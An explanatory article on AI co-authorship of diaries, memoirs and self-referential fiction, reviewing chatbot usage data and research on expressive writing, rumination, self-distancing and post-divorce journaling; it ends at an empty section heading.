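# Risks and Benefits of AI Co-Authorship of Personal Narratives

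## What does it mean for an AI to co-write a personal story?

AI co-authorship of a personal narrative means using a language model, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, to help write about events in one's own life. The narrative can be a diary entry, a memoir, a letter or fiction that only lightly disguises its subject. Psychologists and therapists had studied for decades what people gain and lose by telling their own stories before chatbots could write them, so much of the evidence predates AI co-authorship.

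These three invented examples show the range of requests people might make. A man pastes in a diary entry about a row with his brother and asks the chatbot to make it read better. A retired nurse talks into her phone for forty minutes about her first winter on a children's ward and asks for a memoir chapter based on it. A user who has mentioned that she is forty-one, newly divorced and back in her mother's spare room asks for a short story about "a woman" of forty-one who lies awake in her mother's spare room. The last is a self-referential creative request, a request for fiction whose real subject is the user.

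### How much the AI does

An imagined diary contains the line "Dad drove me to the station and we didn't talk." The table shows what a chatbot might do with it, roughly in order of how much the final wording differs from the writer's own.

| Degree of help | What the AI might produce | What the person still does |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions | "What did you want to say to him?" | Remembers, decides what matters, writes every word |
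| Commenting | "The entry stops before you get out of the car, which is the part a reader will wonder about." | Decides whether the comment is right and writes any change |
| Editing | "Dad drove me to the station. We didn't talk." | Supplies the content and most of the wording, accepts or refuses changes |
| Continuing the text | "I counted lamp posts so I wouldn't have to look at him." | Starts the account, then checks whether the next sentence is true |
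| Drafting | A full page, built from spoken notes about that day | Supplies the memories, reads the result, corrects it |
| Rewriting in another light | "Dad was never a talker. The lift was his goodbye." | Judges whether to believe this reading |
| Turning into fiction | "The girl watched her father's hands on the wheel." | Knows which parts happened, and decides how close the story may come |

Asking and commenting are scaffolding, where the AI asks questions or suggests topics and leaves all the wording to the person. In editing and the levels below it, the AI supplies some of the words, which makes it a co-writer. Rewriting in another light is a form of restorying, or retelling the same events with a different structure, emphasis or style. Restorying can take forms other than prose on a page, and *The House with a Million Windows* (2026) uses interactive fiction for it.

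Editing is the most common case. Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, sorted messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic and found that roughly two-thirds of writing requests were for changes to text the user had supplied, such as correcting, translating or summarising it. Further down the table, the person does a different kind of work. *Delegating Before Learning* (2026), a study of how students use AI for professional messages, describes AI roles ranging from correcting spelling to working out what to say, and somewhere along that range the student becomes a reviewer of machine writing. The students then checked whether the message looked like AI and whether it sounded like them. Those checks may be enough for an email to a manager, but the nurse also needs to check whether the events happened, which can be easy to skip when the draft is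 fluent.

The rows are not ordered by influence, though. If an AI asks "When did your father start shutting you out?", it adds no words to the diary but suggests an interpretation of the father, which correcting twenty commas does not do. *What Influences Readers' and Writers' Perceived Necessity of AI Disclosure?* (2026) reviews earlier schemes for describing AI help and finds that many of them rate originality, effort and initiative separately. For a life story, initiative is probably the most important of these to track, because it includes who first suggested that the silence in the car meant something.

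### Who already does this

Several companies sell these degrees of help as products. Storyworth, for example, regularly sends questions to an older relative and eventually binds the answers into a hardcover book. *When software starts shaping family memory* (Jones, 2026), which The Next Web labels as contributed content, describes two of Storyworth's telephone features. One transcribes the storyteller word for word, including digressions. The other, added in early 2026, asks follow-up questions during the call.

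Its competitor Remento goes further along the scale. Family members choose the questions, the relative answers aloud for up to a year, and an AI turns the raw transcripts into continuous prose for a printed book (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A Mark Cuban-backed AI startup is helping families turn Thanksgiving conversations*). Codes on the pages link to the original recordings, so readers can at least compare the prose with what the relative said. Remento advertises "No writing required" on its website and counts more than a million recorded stories. A third service, Kindred Tales, offers versions with and without AI. The AI version transcribes speech, edits lightly and writes a first draft on request. Its founders told Quiroz-Gutierrez that just over half of customers picked the AI version before 2025, and that 80% do now.

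Private use is harder to count. More than a billion people use ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026). Chatterji and colleagues put relationships and personal reflection at only 1.9% of messages, but ChatGPT handled about 2.6 billion messages a day in June 2025, so that share amounts to around 50 million a day. "Self-expression", a broader category that includes casual chat, more than doubled between August 2024 and June 2026 to 9% of messages, according to OpenAI data reported by Newsday. None of these figures measures diary or memoir writing specifically. OpenAI has a category for "personal writing or communication", but it includes help with emails and social media posts, according to The Nightly's *ChatGPT's most searched*.

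Better evidence of a change in habits comes from people who shared their whole chat histories. Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT* (the same main title as the OpenAI study), collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 users in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. Among the 449 users they could follow over time, the share of conversations devoted mainly to feelings, statements or reflections rose by 13.7 percentage points between the first three active months and the last three. The participants were paid online micro-workers, so the figure is not a national average. These conversations also tend to run longer than most practical requests. In Australian chat logs, Ma, Gero and colleagues (2026), in *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia*, found an average of almost three turns for personal reflection and 2.6 for personal writing, compared with 1.35 for translation.

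Survey results are similar, and they also leave it unclear exactly what people are doing. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026), based on a February survey of 5,119 people, found that about half of US adults use chatbots and one in ten use them for emotional support. Some of that use certainly involves writing. Newsday interviewed a 74-year-old retired psychologist who records her dreams with a chatbot and sometimes asks it to help analyse them. Research has lagged behind use. *Scoping the Landscape of Large Language Model-based Affective Personal Informatics* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) found 45 studies of AI tools for tracking and reflecting on one's emotions, including journaling tools. Of these, 25 appeared in 2025 and 13 in the first half of 2026, and their participants were mostly young people at universities.

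### Why a life story is not an essay

The psychologist Dan McAdams treats a person's life story as part of their personality. He calls this narrative identity, the evolving story by which someone makes sense of their past, present and expected future. *Self-Consciousness as a Construction All the Way Down* describes his three layers of personality. Broad traits, such as how anxious or sociable someone generally is, form the bottom layer. Goals, plans and values form the middle layer, and the life story forms the top. Two sisters can be equally anxious and want much the same things, yet tell quite different stories about how they came to be that way.

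According to McAdams, people start to need a life story when they notice contradictions in themselves. *I want to lift my people up*, a study of life stories among Black Americans in midlife, gives the example of a young person who is outspoken with friends and silent in class. A story explains how both can be the same person. In the theory described in *Adolescents’ Identity Formation*, people build their narrative identity by narrating the important events of their lives, so telling the story is part of creating it. *The Episodic Man*, a psychological study of Donald Trump, describes people as protagonists who can also step back and act as authors of their lives. An AI co-writer takes on part of the author's role. The philosopher Osler (2025), in *Knowing oneself through and with AI*, calls this "narrative co-construction".

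An editor, human or machine, might change "My father left and I became careful with money" to "Because my father left, I became careful with money." In an essay on household saving, this is a routine improvement, and a reader who doubts the causal claim can look for evidence. In a memoir, the "because" is a claim about why the writer is who they are, made by someone who was not there, and only the writer is in a position to check it. *Narrative as active inference* describes the meaning of autobiographical stories as the relations people draw between the people, places and events in their experience, and these are the relations an editor supplies when asked to make a text flow.

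The student is also done with the essay once the teacher has marked it, but a person keeps using a belief about why they are careful with money, and may well draw on it the next time a friend asks for a loan.

Much personal writing has little to do with the writer's identity, and an AI can polish a diary entry about a delayed train as much as the writer likes. A person may also read the AI's explanation of why something happened and leave their inner story unchanged. The theory also doesn't establish that a well-made story leads to a happier life. *Narrative as active inference* cites a moderate positive association between well-being and coherent, meaningful life stories, but this could equally arise because people who are doing well find it easier to tell a coherent story.

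### A good text, or relief

The nurse wants a chapter for her grandchildren. If it is accurate and sounds like her, the AI has done its job, whether or not she feels any different afterwards. Nobody else is going to read the man's diary entry, and he may want to stop going over the row with his brother, or to work out why it got so bad. A polished entry does little to help with either. In psychological experiments on expressive writing, people write privately about a hard experience for 15 to 20 minutes on several days, and the text does not have to be good.

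The opposite mismatch also occurs. If a daughter needs four decent paragraphs for a eulogy she must give tomorrow morning, a chatbot that responds with a series of gentle questions about her loss is giving her the wrong kind of help.

*StorySage* (Talaei, Hippler and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that interviews people about their memories, drafts an autobiography from their answers and lets them revise it. Twenty adults who tested an early prototype found invented details in the finished autobiography and missed their own voice in it. They also said they valued the mental stimulation of writing a memoir. A better drafting system can fix the first two problems, but it can't replace the stimulation of writing and might reduce it, since people have less reason to write when the draft is already good. A later study with 28 users reported better conversational flow, completeness and satisfaction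 than with a simpler system. These gains are worthwhile, but a person can be satisfied with an autobiography without understanding their life any better.

A chatbot probably can't tell from the request alone whether a user wants a text or relief. In the four-country study, one of the two researchers read 100 expressive conversations from each country. Few were purely emotional. Nearly all contained a request for information, advice or a task, and the request was about what the person had disclosed. The woman in her mother's spare room fits this pattern, since she has asked for a short story and may want exactly that.

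### Trials, control groups and effect sizes

A reader can judge whether a text is good, but it is harder to establish whether writing it brought relief, because many people feel better a month after a bad event whatever they do. Researchers usually address this with a randomised trial, in which they assign people at random either to receive the help or to join a control group that gets something else or nothing. The groups should then differ on average only in the help they received. Researchers often report the result as an effect size, which is the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely individuals vary around the average. It is written *d* or *g*, where *g* includes a correction for small samples.

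Suppose 200 people have recently lost their jobs. Half of them write about it and half write about something neutral. A month later, the first group averages 22 points on a distress questionnaire and the control group averages 24, with a standard deviation of 10. The effect size is the 2-point difference divided by 10, or 0.2. By a common rule of thumb, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If the scores follow a bell curve, an effect of 0.2 means that about 58% of the people who wrote about losing their job are less distressed than the average person in the control group. With no effect, it would be 50%. The benefit can be worth having because writing takes so little time, but no individual can count on noticing it.

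What a study of AI-assisted writing can show depends heavily on what its control group does. *Exploring the Effects of Generative AI Assistance on Writing Self-Efficacy* (2026) compared people who used ChatGPT only for ideas, only for sentences, for both, or not at all. The fourth group still wrote, so any difference between it and the others can be attributed to the AI. If its members had written nothing, the comparison would have mixed the effect of AI help with the effect of writing. For example, if people who keep a diary with AI do better than people who do nothing, the whole benefit may come from keeping a diary.

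## Does writing about a painful experience help?

Psychologists have run hundreds of trials of expressive writing since the 1980s. On average, people who write about a painful experience do slightly better weeks or months later than people who write about something dull. The difference is small enough that reviewers disagree about whether writing relieves depression at all, and nobody has settled why it would help. In nearly all of these trials, people wrote without help, so the results give a baseline for judging what an AI adds or takes away.

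### What people do in these trials

The psychologist James Pennebaker devised the task, and most later trials have kept close to his version.

1. Researchers measure each person's health or mood, then assign people at random to write about a painful experience or about something trivial.
2. The writer spends 15 to 20 minutes alone, writing about their deepest thoughts and feelings. The standard wording, which Reinhold, Bürkner and Holling (2018) quote in *Effects of expressive writing on depressive symptoms*, tells people to "really let go", to ignore spelling and grammar, and to keep writing until the time is up. They may connect the event with their parents, lovers or friends, or with the person they would like to be.
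3. They do this again on two to four more days, usually in a row, about the same event or a new one.
4. The control group keeps the same timetable but describes, say, the room or their plans for the day, and leaves feelings out.
5. Weeks or months later, the researchers repeat their measurements and compare the groups.

The researchers promise confidentiality, and nobody replies to what the person writes. Writing to a chatbot is a different task because the chatbot always replies.

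### The first experiment

In November 1983, 46 psychology students in Dallas wrote in private cubicles for 15 minutes on each of four evenings, in an experiment reported in *Confronting a Traumatic Event* (Pennebaker and Beall, 1986). Pennebaker and Beall wanted to know which part of confiding mattered, so they had one group write only about the facts of a trauma, another only about the feelings it evoked, and a third about both. A control group described things like their shoes or a tree. Many of the trauma essays were harrowing; one woman wrote that she had taught her brother to sail and that he drowned on his first trip alone.

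The students rated their mood before and after each session. The student health centre later supplied the number of times each student had visited for illness between late August and the experiment, and between the experiment and mid-May.

| What the students wrote about | Change in negative mood after writing | Illness visits per student, before | Illness visits per student, after |
|---|---|---|---|
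| A trivial topic (12 students) | −1.0 | 0.33 | 1.33 |
| Feelings only (12 students) | +1.7 | 0.33 | 1.58 |
| Facts only (11 students) | +0.6 | 0.27 | 1.45 |
| Facts and feelings (11 students) | +3.8 | 0.54 | 0.54 |

The students who wrote about both facts and feelings felt worst right after writing, and they were the only group whose visits did not increase. *Experimental Disclosure and Its Moderators* (Frattaroli, 2006) describes this as a reduction in visits, which is slightly inaccurate. The number of visits stayed the same, although the second period was more than twice as long as the first.

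Those 11 students made six visits before the experiment and six after it, while the 12 in the control group made four before and 16 after. With so few visits, two or three students being ill more than usual that winter could have changed the result. The result also narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (*p* = .055, against a threshold of .05). After the last session, the researchers told everyone that writing might be good for their health, so some students may have made fewer visits because they expected to be healthy. Some students had also started writing on their own by the time of the follow-up.

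Pennebaker and Beall called their results "promising rather than definitive". One student from the facts-and-feelings group commented months later, "It made me think a lot—But I'm still in the same situation."

### How large the benefit is

One of the most dependable effects of writing about a painful experience is feeling worse right afterwards. *Written Emotional Expression* (Smyth, 1998), a meta-analysis that pooled the results of many trials, found a large rise in distress from before the writing to after it (*d* = 0.84). Trials with a larger rise did not later show a larger benefit, so being upset after a session isn't a sign that the exercise is working.

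*The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress* (2023), another meta-analysis, found that any improvement emerged only at follow-up. The table shows how much the main reviews differ on the size of the improvement. Positive numbers mean that the writers did better.

| Meta-analysis | Trials | People and outcomes | Average effect (*d* or *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|
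| Smyth, 1998 | 13 | Healthy people; physical health, well-being and everyday functioning | 0.47 |
| Frattaroli, 2006 | 146 | Healthy people and patients; a wide range of outcomes | 0.15 |
| Reinhold and colleagues, 2018 | 39 | Physically healthy adults without PTSD; depressive symptoms | No significant lasting effect |
| *The delayed, durable effect of expressive writing on depression, anxiety and stress*, 2023 | 31 | 4,012 healthy people or people with mild symptoms; depression, anxiety and stress | 0.12 |

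Frattaroli reported her result as a correlation, *r* = .075. For two groups of equal size, *d* = 2*r* / √(1 − *r*²), which gives 0.15.

Smyth's average effect of 0.47 would make about an hour of writing as effective as many established psychological treatments. The small amount of evidence, 13 studies with 806 people in all, is a more likely problem with the figure than the involvement of Pennebaker's own laboratory. He was an author of eight of the studies, but the other five had a slightly higher average effect. Frattaroli included 11 times as many trials, among them many dissertations and newer versions of the task such as writing about future goals, and the average effect fell by two-thirds.

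The two most recent reviews in the table may not contradict each other. Reinhold and colleagues looked only at depression and excluded trials that recruited people because of a trauma. Their failure to find a significant effect also doesn't show that there is none, since an effect of 0.12 is easy to miss. But Rude, Lantrip and colleagues (2023), in *Chasing elusive expressive writing effects*, cite two older meta-analyses, of 61 and 30 studies, that also found no effects.

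The reviews also disagree on how to space the writing sessions, so they offer little guidance to someone deciding whether to write on consecutive evenings or once a week. Smyth found larger effects when the sessions were spread over a longer period, Frattaroli found that spacing made no difference, and the 2023 review found that gaps of one to three days worked best.

If the true effect is 0.12, writing would lower the average distress score by 1.2 points in the earlier example of people who had lost their jobs, where scores had a standard deviation of 10. The average writer would end up less distressed than about 55% of the control group, compared with 50% if writing had no effect. About 21 people would have to write for one more of them to score below the control group's midpoint. The uncertainty around the estimate runs from 0.04 to 0.21, so the 55% could be anywhere from 52% to 58%.

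An average of 0.12 could come from everyone improving by that amount, but it could equally come from a few people who gain a lot, many who notice nothing and some who get worse.

Reported effects are much larger in trials with people who have post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD). Reinhold and colleagues cite a 2013 meta-analysis of nine studies in which trained therapists ran the writing sessions, with an average effect of 0.81. *Journal therapy*, a guide from the therapist directory GoodTherapy, quotes a network meta-analysis, which compares several treatments at once through the control groups they share. Compared with a waiting list, expressive writing reduced symptoms by 0.43 standard deviations, an enhanced form of it by 0.81 and psychotherapy by 0.78.

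A waiting list is a weak comparison because the people on it get nothing and know it, whereas the writers have a task, some attention and a reason to expect improvement. In the network meta-analysis, a condition labelled "NW", probably neutral writing, also did better than the waiting list. If NW does mean neutral writing, part of the 0.43 comes from joining a study and writing anything at all. The larger figures also come from treatments that involved more than writing privately, and in a few trials with traumatised people, writing on their own did harm.

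### Why it might help

The psychologist Laura King, who has run several of these experiments, wrote in 2002 that expressive writing has health benefits and that "no one really knows why". Pennebaker and Beall began with the theory that inhibition, or keeping a painful experience to oneself, takes physical effort, that years of this effort wear the body down, and that writing ends it. Surveys gave the theory some support, because people who had never told anyone about a childhood trauma reported more health problems than those who had told someone.

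Their own experiment fits the theory less well than it first appears. Only the students who wrote about both facts and feelings seemed to benefit, yet those who wrote only facts were about as likely to reveal something personal that they had told few people or nobody (seven of 11, compared with six of 11). The theory could still hold if the facts-only group was holding back its feelings.

Later tests further weakened the theory. Frattaroli describes a 1992 experiment in which people assigned to write about traumas they had kept secret benefited no more than people assigned to write about traumas they had already confided. In another study, people who habitually hold themselves back gained less from writing than people who don't, the reverse of what the theory predicts.

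A second explanation is that writing works like exposure therapy, in which a patient with a phobia faces the feared thing repeatedly until the fear fades. Someone who writes about the same car crash for four days might get used to the memory in the same way. This would explain why people feel bad at first, and it is the idea behind written exposure therapy, a PTSD treatment in which patients write about the trauma repeatedly. Some trials of ordinary expressive writing found that people had fewer intrusive thoughts about the event afterwards and avoided it less, but others found no change.

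The third explanation, which matters most for AI co-authorship, holds that writing turns a jumble of images and feelings into an account with causes and consequences, which a person can then fit into the rest of their life. Pennebaker pooled five of his own studies and found that the people who benefited most had used words such as "because" and "realise" increasingly often from the first session to the last. But Smyth and co-authors point out that this evidence is only correlational. A woman may start writing "I realise now" because she is getting over her divorce for other reasons.

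*The Health Benefits of Autobiographical Writing* (Valtonen, 2020) describes an experiment by Lyubomirsky, Sousa and Dickerhoof that comes closer to testing whether writing helps. Twenty students wrote about their worst experience for 15 minutes on each of three days, while another 20 only thought about theirs for the same length of time. Four weeks later, the writers reported better health and more satisfaction with life than the thinkers. The thinkers were also less satisfied than students who had done neither.

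So something about putting the experience into words seems to matter, and organising it may well be the reason. Writing is also slower than thinking and leaves a page that the person can put away, which could also explain the benefit. If the benefit does come from working out why things happened, a chatbot that supplies the explanation might do the work that would have helped the writer, though none of these experiments tested that.

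### Writing about someone else's trauma

All three explanations assume that the event happened to the writer. *Emotional Expression and Physical Health* (Greenberg, Wortman and Stone, 1996) tested this assumption. The researchers screened 600 female students and recruited women who had been through something severe, such as an assault or the death of a parent. One group wrote about the worst thing that had ever happened to them. These women first summarized the facts, and a professional writer edited the summaries and removed any mention of emotion.

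Each woman in a second group then received one of the summaries, which described an event she had not experienced. She read it for five minutes, closed her eyes, imagined living through the event, and wrote about her feelings as if it had happened to her. A control group described the campus. Everyone wrote once, for 30 minutes.

Over the next month, 9% of the women who had written about their own trauma saw a doctor because of illness, compared with 12% of those who had written about an imaginary one and 26% of the control group. Before the experiment, the rate had been between 12% and 15% in all three groups. The women who had written about an imaginary trauma were less depressed immediately after writing than those who had written about their own. During the following month, the women who had written about their own trauma also reported more fatigue and more effort to avoid thinking about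 what had happened.

These numbers are also small. The difference in visits was only marginally significant until the researchers reduced three extreme scores, and neither kind of writing improved psychological symptoms. Participants could not have spent years suppressing an imaginary trauma they had just read about, so the study is much stronger evidence against the inhibition theory than it is evidence that writing about imaginary traumas keeps people healthy.

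Greenberg and colleagues suggest that the women practised handling strong emotion at a safe distance and became more confident that they could. Other researchers have extended this idea, known as self-regulation, to expressive writing in general. It would explain why the event needn't be real for the writing to help, but the experiment didn't measure whether the women's confidence had changed.

This is somewhat encouraging for fiction, because it suggests that a story doesn't have to be true to help its author, and that invention may make the writing easier to bear. But the woman who asks for a story about "a woman" in her mother's spare room fits neither group, because she is placing an invented character in her own circumstances. Greenberg and colleagues took care to give participants events they had not lived through, and the participants did all the imagining and writing themselves.

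Two raters who did not know which essays were real and which were imaginary picked out the real one in about 26 of 32 pairs. The real essays had more sensory detail, such as the smell of a stepfather's cigarettes, and more mixed feelings about the people who had done the harm. Some of the imaginary ones were melodramatic, with one-sided villains. A person who turns their own life into fiction could lose some of that ambivalence, which may be the part worth keeping for someone trying to understand a parent.

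### Leaving the pain out

If people can benefit from writing about a trauma they never had, the writing may not need to be about trauma at all. In *Positive expressive writing interventions, subjective health and wellbeing in non-clinical populations*, Hoult, Wetherell and colleagues (2025) reviewed 51 studies of people writing about good things. The most consistent results came from writing letters of gratitude and from describing one's "best possible self", a future in which everything has gone as well as it could. Writing about happy experiences had more mixed results. In five studies, people looked for the benefits in something bad that had happened, which had little effect.

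The improvements were mostly in happiness, optimism and similar feelings, with less consistent effects on anxiety, stress and physical health. The design of the studies may partly explain this. Hoult and colleagues note that researchers who tested best-possible-self and gratitude writing mainly measured positive emotions and well-being, while those who tested other kinds of writing more often measured anxiety and depression. People who had just spent 15 minutes describing a wonderful future would also probably score higher on optimism.

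The quality of the research is a bigger worry. Hoult and colleagues rated 32 of the studies as poor, the other 19 as fair and none as good. The most common serious fault was analysing only the people who finished, which makes an exercise look more helpful than it is if unhappy people quit. Positive writing does seem to spare people the immediate drop in mood, which is an advantage for someone writing alone at home. It is much less certain whether it does as much for someone with something painful on their mind.

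### People who write more

Expressive writing takes effort, and many people don't keep it up. *The Use of Expressive Writing in Healthcare Professionals* (Guasconi, Dibennardo and colleagues, 2026), a review of seven studies, describes an online programme in which 1,103 nurses enrolled, 430 completed at least one session and 154 completed all five. The programme did not significantly reduce stress. In a smaller study, 31 of 58 hospital staff finished, and their average stress score dropped from about 51 to 32. That is a large drop, but people who complete five sessions are probably the ones who find them useful. Only one of the seven studies was a randomised trial.

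Perhaps the average effect is small because so many participants barely try. Rude and colleagues examined this idea with 833 students at the University of Texas, who wrote online for 15 minutes on each of three days. The researchers randomly assigned them to the standard expressive task, a description of how they used their time, or the standard task with an extra introduction. In that introduction, the researchers told writers that painful emotions come and go for everyone and asked them to treat themselves as kindly as they would a close friend.

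Two weeks after the last session, the three groups' depression scores did not differ significantly. The averages, adjusted for starting scores, were 21.4 for standard writing, 20.7 for the version that encouraged acceptance and 20.8 for the control task.

The groups differed only among the students who wrote the most, the 29% or so who wrote more than roughly 1,725 words in total, or 575 a session. Among them, those who had received the encouragement, a few kind sentences at the start, were less depressed than both the control group and the standard writers. Pennebaker's standard version of expressive writing did no better than describing one's day, however much the students wrote.

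Rude and colleagues used length as a rough measure of how deeply people engaged. Students who wrote more tended to say they had followed the instructions more closely and to feel worse right afterwards, but both correlations were weak (0.20 and −0.16). The encouragement did not make people write noticeably more than the standard instructions did, so it may have worked by changing how they saw their feelings.

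The main limit is that the students were not randomly assigned to write long or short essays. People who write at length may be more fluent or more ready to change, and could have gained more for that reason. Telling a reluctant person to write 600 words an evening might therefore achieve nothing. To find out, researchers would have to vary people's motivation to engage and measure engagement by something better than word count, which would be an even weaker measure if a chatbot were supplying the words.

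## When does going back over an experience make people worse?

Expressive writing has a small benefit on average, but some people may still end up worse off. The best clues about who they are come from research on rumination, which is repetitive, passive dwelling on one's distress, its causes and its consequences. Ruminating can look much like following the standard writing instructions, because both involve repeatedly returning to the worst thing in one's life and looking for reasons.

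### Dwelling on a low mood

In 1991 the psychologist Susan Nolen-Hoeksema proposed response styles theory, which concerns how people respond to feeling low. Some ruminate, focusing on the feeling and what it might mean, while others distract themselves. She argued that rumination deepens and prolongs the low mood and that distraction relieves it. Her questionnaire measures how often people respond to sadness with thoughts such as "Why do I always react this way?" (quoted in Edward Watkins, *Constructive and Unconstructive Repetitive Thought*, 2008).

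*Making “Joy Pie” to Stay Joyful*, a study of self-care among students, summarises Nolen-Hoeksema's explanation of the harm. A low mood brings gloomy memories to mind, and people use them to interpret their present situation. Their thinking becomes more pessimistic, so they solve problems less well. They also stop doing practical things that would keep new problems from building up. The man who fell out with his brother might remember every earlier slight, decide that ringing him would be pointless, and go into a second week without speaking to him.

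People who are becoming depressed for other reasons may also ruminate more, so researchers test the theory by instructing some people to ruminate. One group thinks about its feelings and what they mean, while the other thinks about something neutral, such as geographic locations (*Maladaptive Rumination as a Transdiagnostic Mediator of Vulnerability and Outcome in Psychopathology*). In an early experiment, rumination worsened the mood of depressed participants and distraction improved it. According to *Indecisiveness moderates the relationship between rumination modes and depressive symptoms*, later experiments found the same result in patients and in healthy people whom the researchers had first put in a bad mood.

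The method doesn't always work. In *Experimental induction of state rumination*, Michel-Kröhler, Wessa and Berti (2023) ran four experiments with 468 people, using instructions to concentrate on a personal goal that still bothered them. The instructions mostly made people ruminate, but the results were mixed. In *The impact of rumination on fibromyalgia pain after physical activity*, the instructions changed neither how much people ruminated nor how they felt.

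These experiments also measure only what happens shortly after the instructions. Evidence about longer periods comes from studies that follow people over time. *Dysregulation in level of goal and action identification across psychological disorders* reports that rumination predicts later episodes of depression, and that rumination about a trauma predicts who will still have post-traumatic stress six months to three years afterwards.

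Cova, Garcia and colleagues (2019), in *Adaptive Reflection on Negative Emotional Experiences*, note that people usually need some reflection to come to terms with what has happened to them, and that trying to suppress painful thoughts often backfires. Nolen-Hoeksema and her co-workers divided rumination into brooding and reflection. Brooding is "a passive comparison of one's current situation with some unachieved standard", with much self-blame and regret. Reflection means deliberately turning inward to solve a problem and feel better.

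Brooding is more clearly linked to depression than reflection is, but reflection does not reliably help. Cova and colleagues cite research that found no link between reflection and personal growth after adversity, and other studies in which reflection did harm, though less than brooding. *Memory Specificity and Mindfulness Jointly Moderate the Effect of Reflective Pondering* describes how reflection might turn into brooding. Someone in a low mood tries to understand an event, negative memories come to mind most easily, and the person starts judging themselves for what they remember. This could happen while writing a single diary entry.

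### Asking why and asking how

Watkins thinks that whether going back over an experience makes people worse depends largely on how abstract their thinking is. Abstract thinking is about general causes and meanings, as in "why is this always happening to me?", an example from *Development and validation of a measure of concrete and abstract thinking*. That question has no obvious answer and encourages people to judge their whole character. Concrete thinking stays with one event, how it unfolded and what the person could do next, and includes questions that have an answer, such as "what did he say just before I left?"

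He tested this by having 69 people write about a failure that the experiment had set up. One group answered questions such as "Why did you feel this way?" and the other answered questions such as "How did you feel moment-by-moment?" The more prone people were to rumination, the more the "why" questions worsened their mood 12 hours later, relative to the "how" questions. The "why" group as a whole also had more intrusive thoughts about the failure.

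Both groups wrote about the same kind of event, so the difference must come from the questions. That makes this experiment unusually relevant to scaffolding, where questions are most of what the AI contributes. However, the experiment used a staged failure, which is trivial next to a divorce, and followed participants for only half a day. Cova and colleagues cite longer clinical trials in which training in concrete thinking reduced both rumination and symptoms of depression and anxiety.

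### Stepping back

The psychologists Ethan Kross and Özlem Ayduk disagree with Watkins about asking "why". They think people need explanations for painful events and can look for them safely if they first step back from the experience, which they call self-distancing. A person can do this by picturing the scene as an onlooker, referring to themselves in the third person, or imagining how the event will look years from now. The harmful alternative is self-immersion, which means reliving the event through one's own eyes.

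The two theories agree about brooding but differ on almost everything else. The table applies them to sentences the man might write about the row with his brother.

| What he writes | Watkins's theory | Kross and Ayduk's theory |
|---|---|---|
| "Why does he always do this to me?" | Harmful, because it is abstract | Harmful, because he is immersed in it |
| "He put his keys down and said I'd never paid Dad back, and my face went hot." | Helpful, because it is concrete | Risky, because he is reliving the scene |
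| "Why did those two brothers end up shouting about money?" | Risky, because it still looks for causes | Helpful, because he is explaining from a distance |

Kross and Ayduk's experiments support their view about as well as Watkins's support his. Cova and colleagues report that people who analysed a bad experience from a distance felt less upset, immediately and at follow-up, ruminated less, and had lower blood pressure. Studies of people with major depression had similar results.

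Experiments support both theories, but the theories give opposite advice about the last two rows. Cova and colleagues suggest that the instructions may overlap. Watkins sometimes has people imagine a "movie" of how the event unfolded, and someone watching a film of themselves is already seeing the event from the outside. Both methods may also work just by interrupting brooding.

Cova and colleagues found only one experiment that compared the two ideas directly, led by Rude, who later added the kind introduction to the expressive writing task. It compared concrete thinking about a social rejection with two kinds of abstract thinking, one that judged the self and one that didn't. Abstract thinking without judgement had the best results. If that holds up, asking "why" is harmful mainly when people expect the answer to be something wrong with them.

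A larger body of evidence tends to support the same conclusion. In a meta-analysis of ways of handling emotion, which Cova and colleagues also cite, looking at events from another perspective had the largest benefit. Thinking about the causes and implications of one's feelings had a negative effect, and letting oneself feel the event as if one were there had a smaller negative effect. The last result fits poorly with Watkins's recommendation to attend to moment-by-moment experience.

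Turning one's life into fiction might help a person self-distance, but writing in the third person doesn't guarantee it. The woman in her mother's spare room made that switch when she asked the chatbot for a story about "a woman", but a story can say "she" throughout and still keep the reader inside one sleepless character's head. Kross and Ayduk also warn that distance by itself can become a habit of avoidance. They say the benefit comes from using it to think the experience through.

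### Writing about a marriage that has just ended

Sbarra and colleagues (2013), in *Expressive Writing Can Impede Emotional Recovery Following Marital Separation*, studied people in much the same position as this woman. Ninety adults, 32 of them men, completed the writing. They had separated from their spouses about three months earlier, on average. The researchers randomly assigned each of them to one of three tasks, for 20 minutes a day on three consecutive days:

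- **Traditional expressive writing:** the standard task, with the relationship and the separation as the subject.
- **Narrative expressive writing:** the story of the marriage and how it ended, with a beginning, a middle and an imagined end somewhere in the future. They could tell it in the first person or as an observer.
- **Control writing:** the plain facts of their day, such as when the alarm woke them and what they ate for breakfast.

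The researchers also assessed how prone people were to brood and how actively they were searching for meaning in the separation. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *It was a dark and stormy divorce*, they expected both kinds of expressive writing to help more than the control task, with the story helping most. They also expected the brooders and the people searching for meaning to benefit the most.

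Instead, people who had been searching for meaning were in a significantly worse emotional state up to nine months later if they had done either kind of expressive writing than if they had described their day. The Association for Psychological Science's *Post-Divorce Journaling May Hinder Healing for Some* reports the same pattern for people who brooded. Those who brooded little did about equally well whichever task they were given.

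Participants were told to write a coherent account that included the future, which is close to what many people would recommend to someone trying to make sense of a divorce. Those searching for meaning still did worse than people who wrote about everyday topics such as breakfast. A chatbot can produce such an account in seconds, but this result suggests that coherence alone may not help a distressed writer.

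Sbarra and his co-authors suggested that many people who search for meaning never find it, and that three more sessions of searching may have made the search feel more futile. They also pointed out that the separation was still unfolding when participants wrote about it. Sbarra's simpler explanation was that people who already go over and over something will feel worse if someone tells them to go over it again.

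The study's title goes further than its design allows. Every participant wrote something, so nobody knows how the people searching for meaning would have done without writing. Those in the control group reported less distress about the separation than anyone else. Expressive writing may have hurt the searchers, or the control task of describing an ordinary day may have helped them by turning their attention to meals, laundry and the rest of a life they had to reorganise. Sbarra considers the second explanation plausible and says it needs testing. The advice for a person choosing between the two kinds of writing would be the same either way, but whether to call expressive writing dangerous depends on which explanation is right.

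### What the reanalyses added

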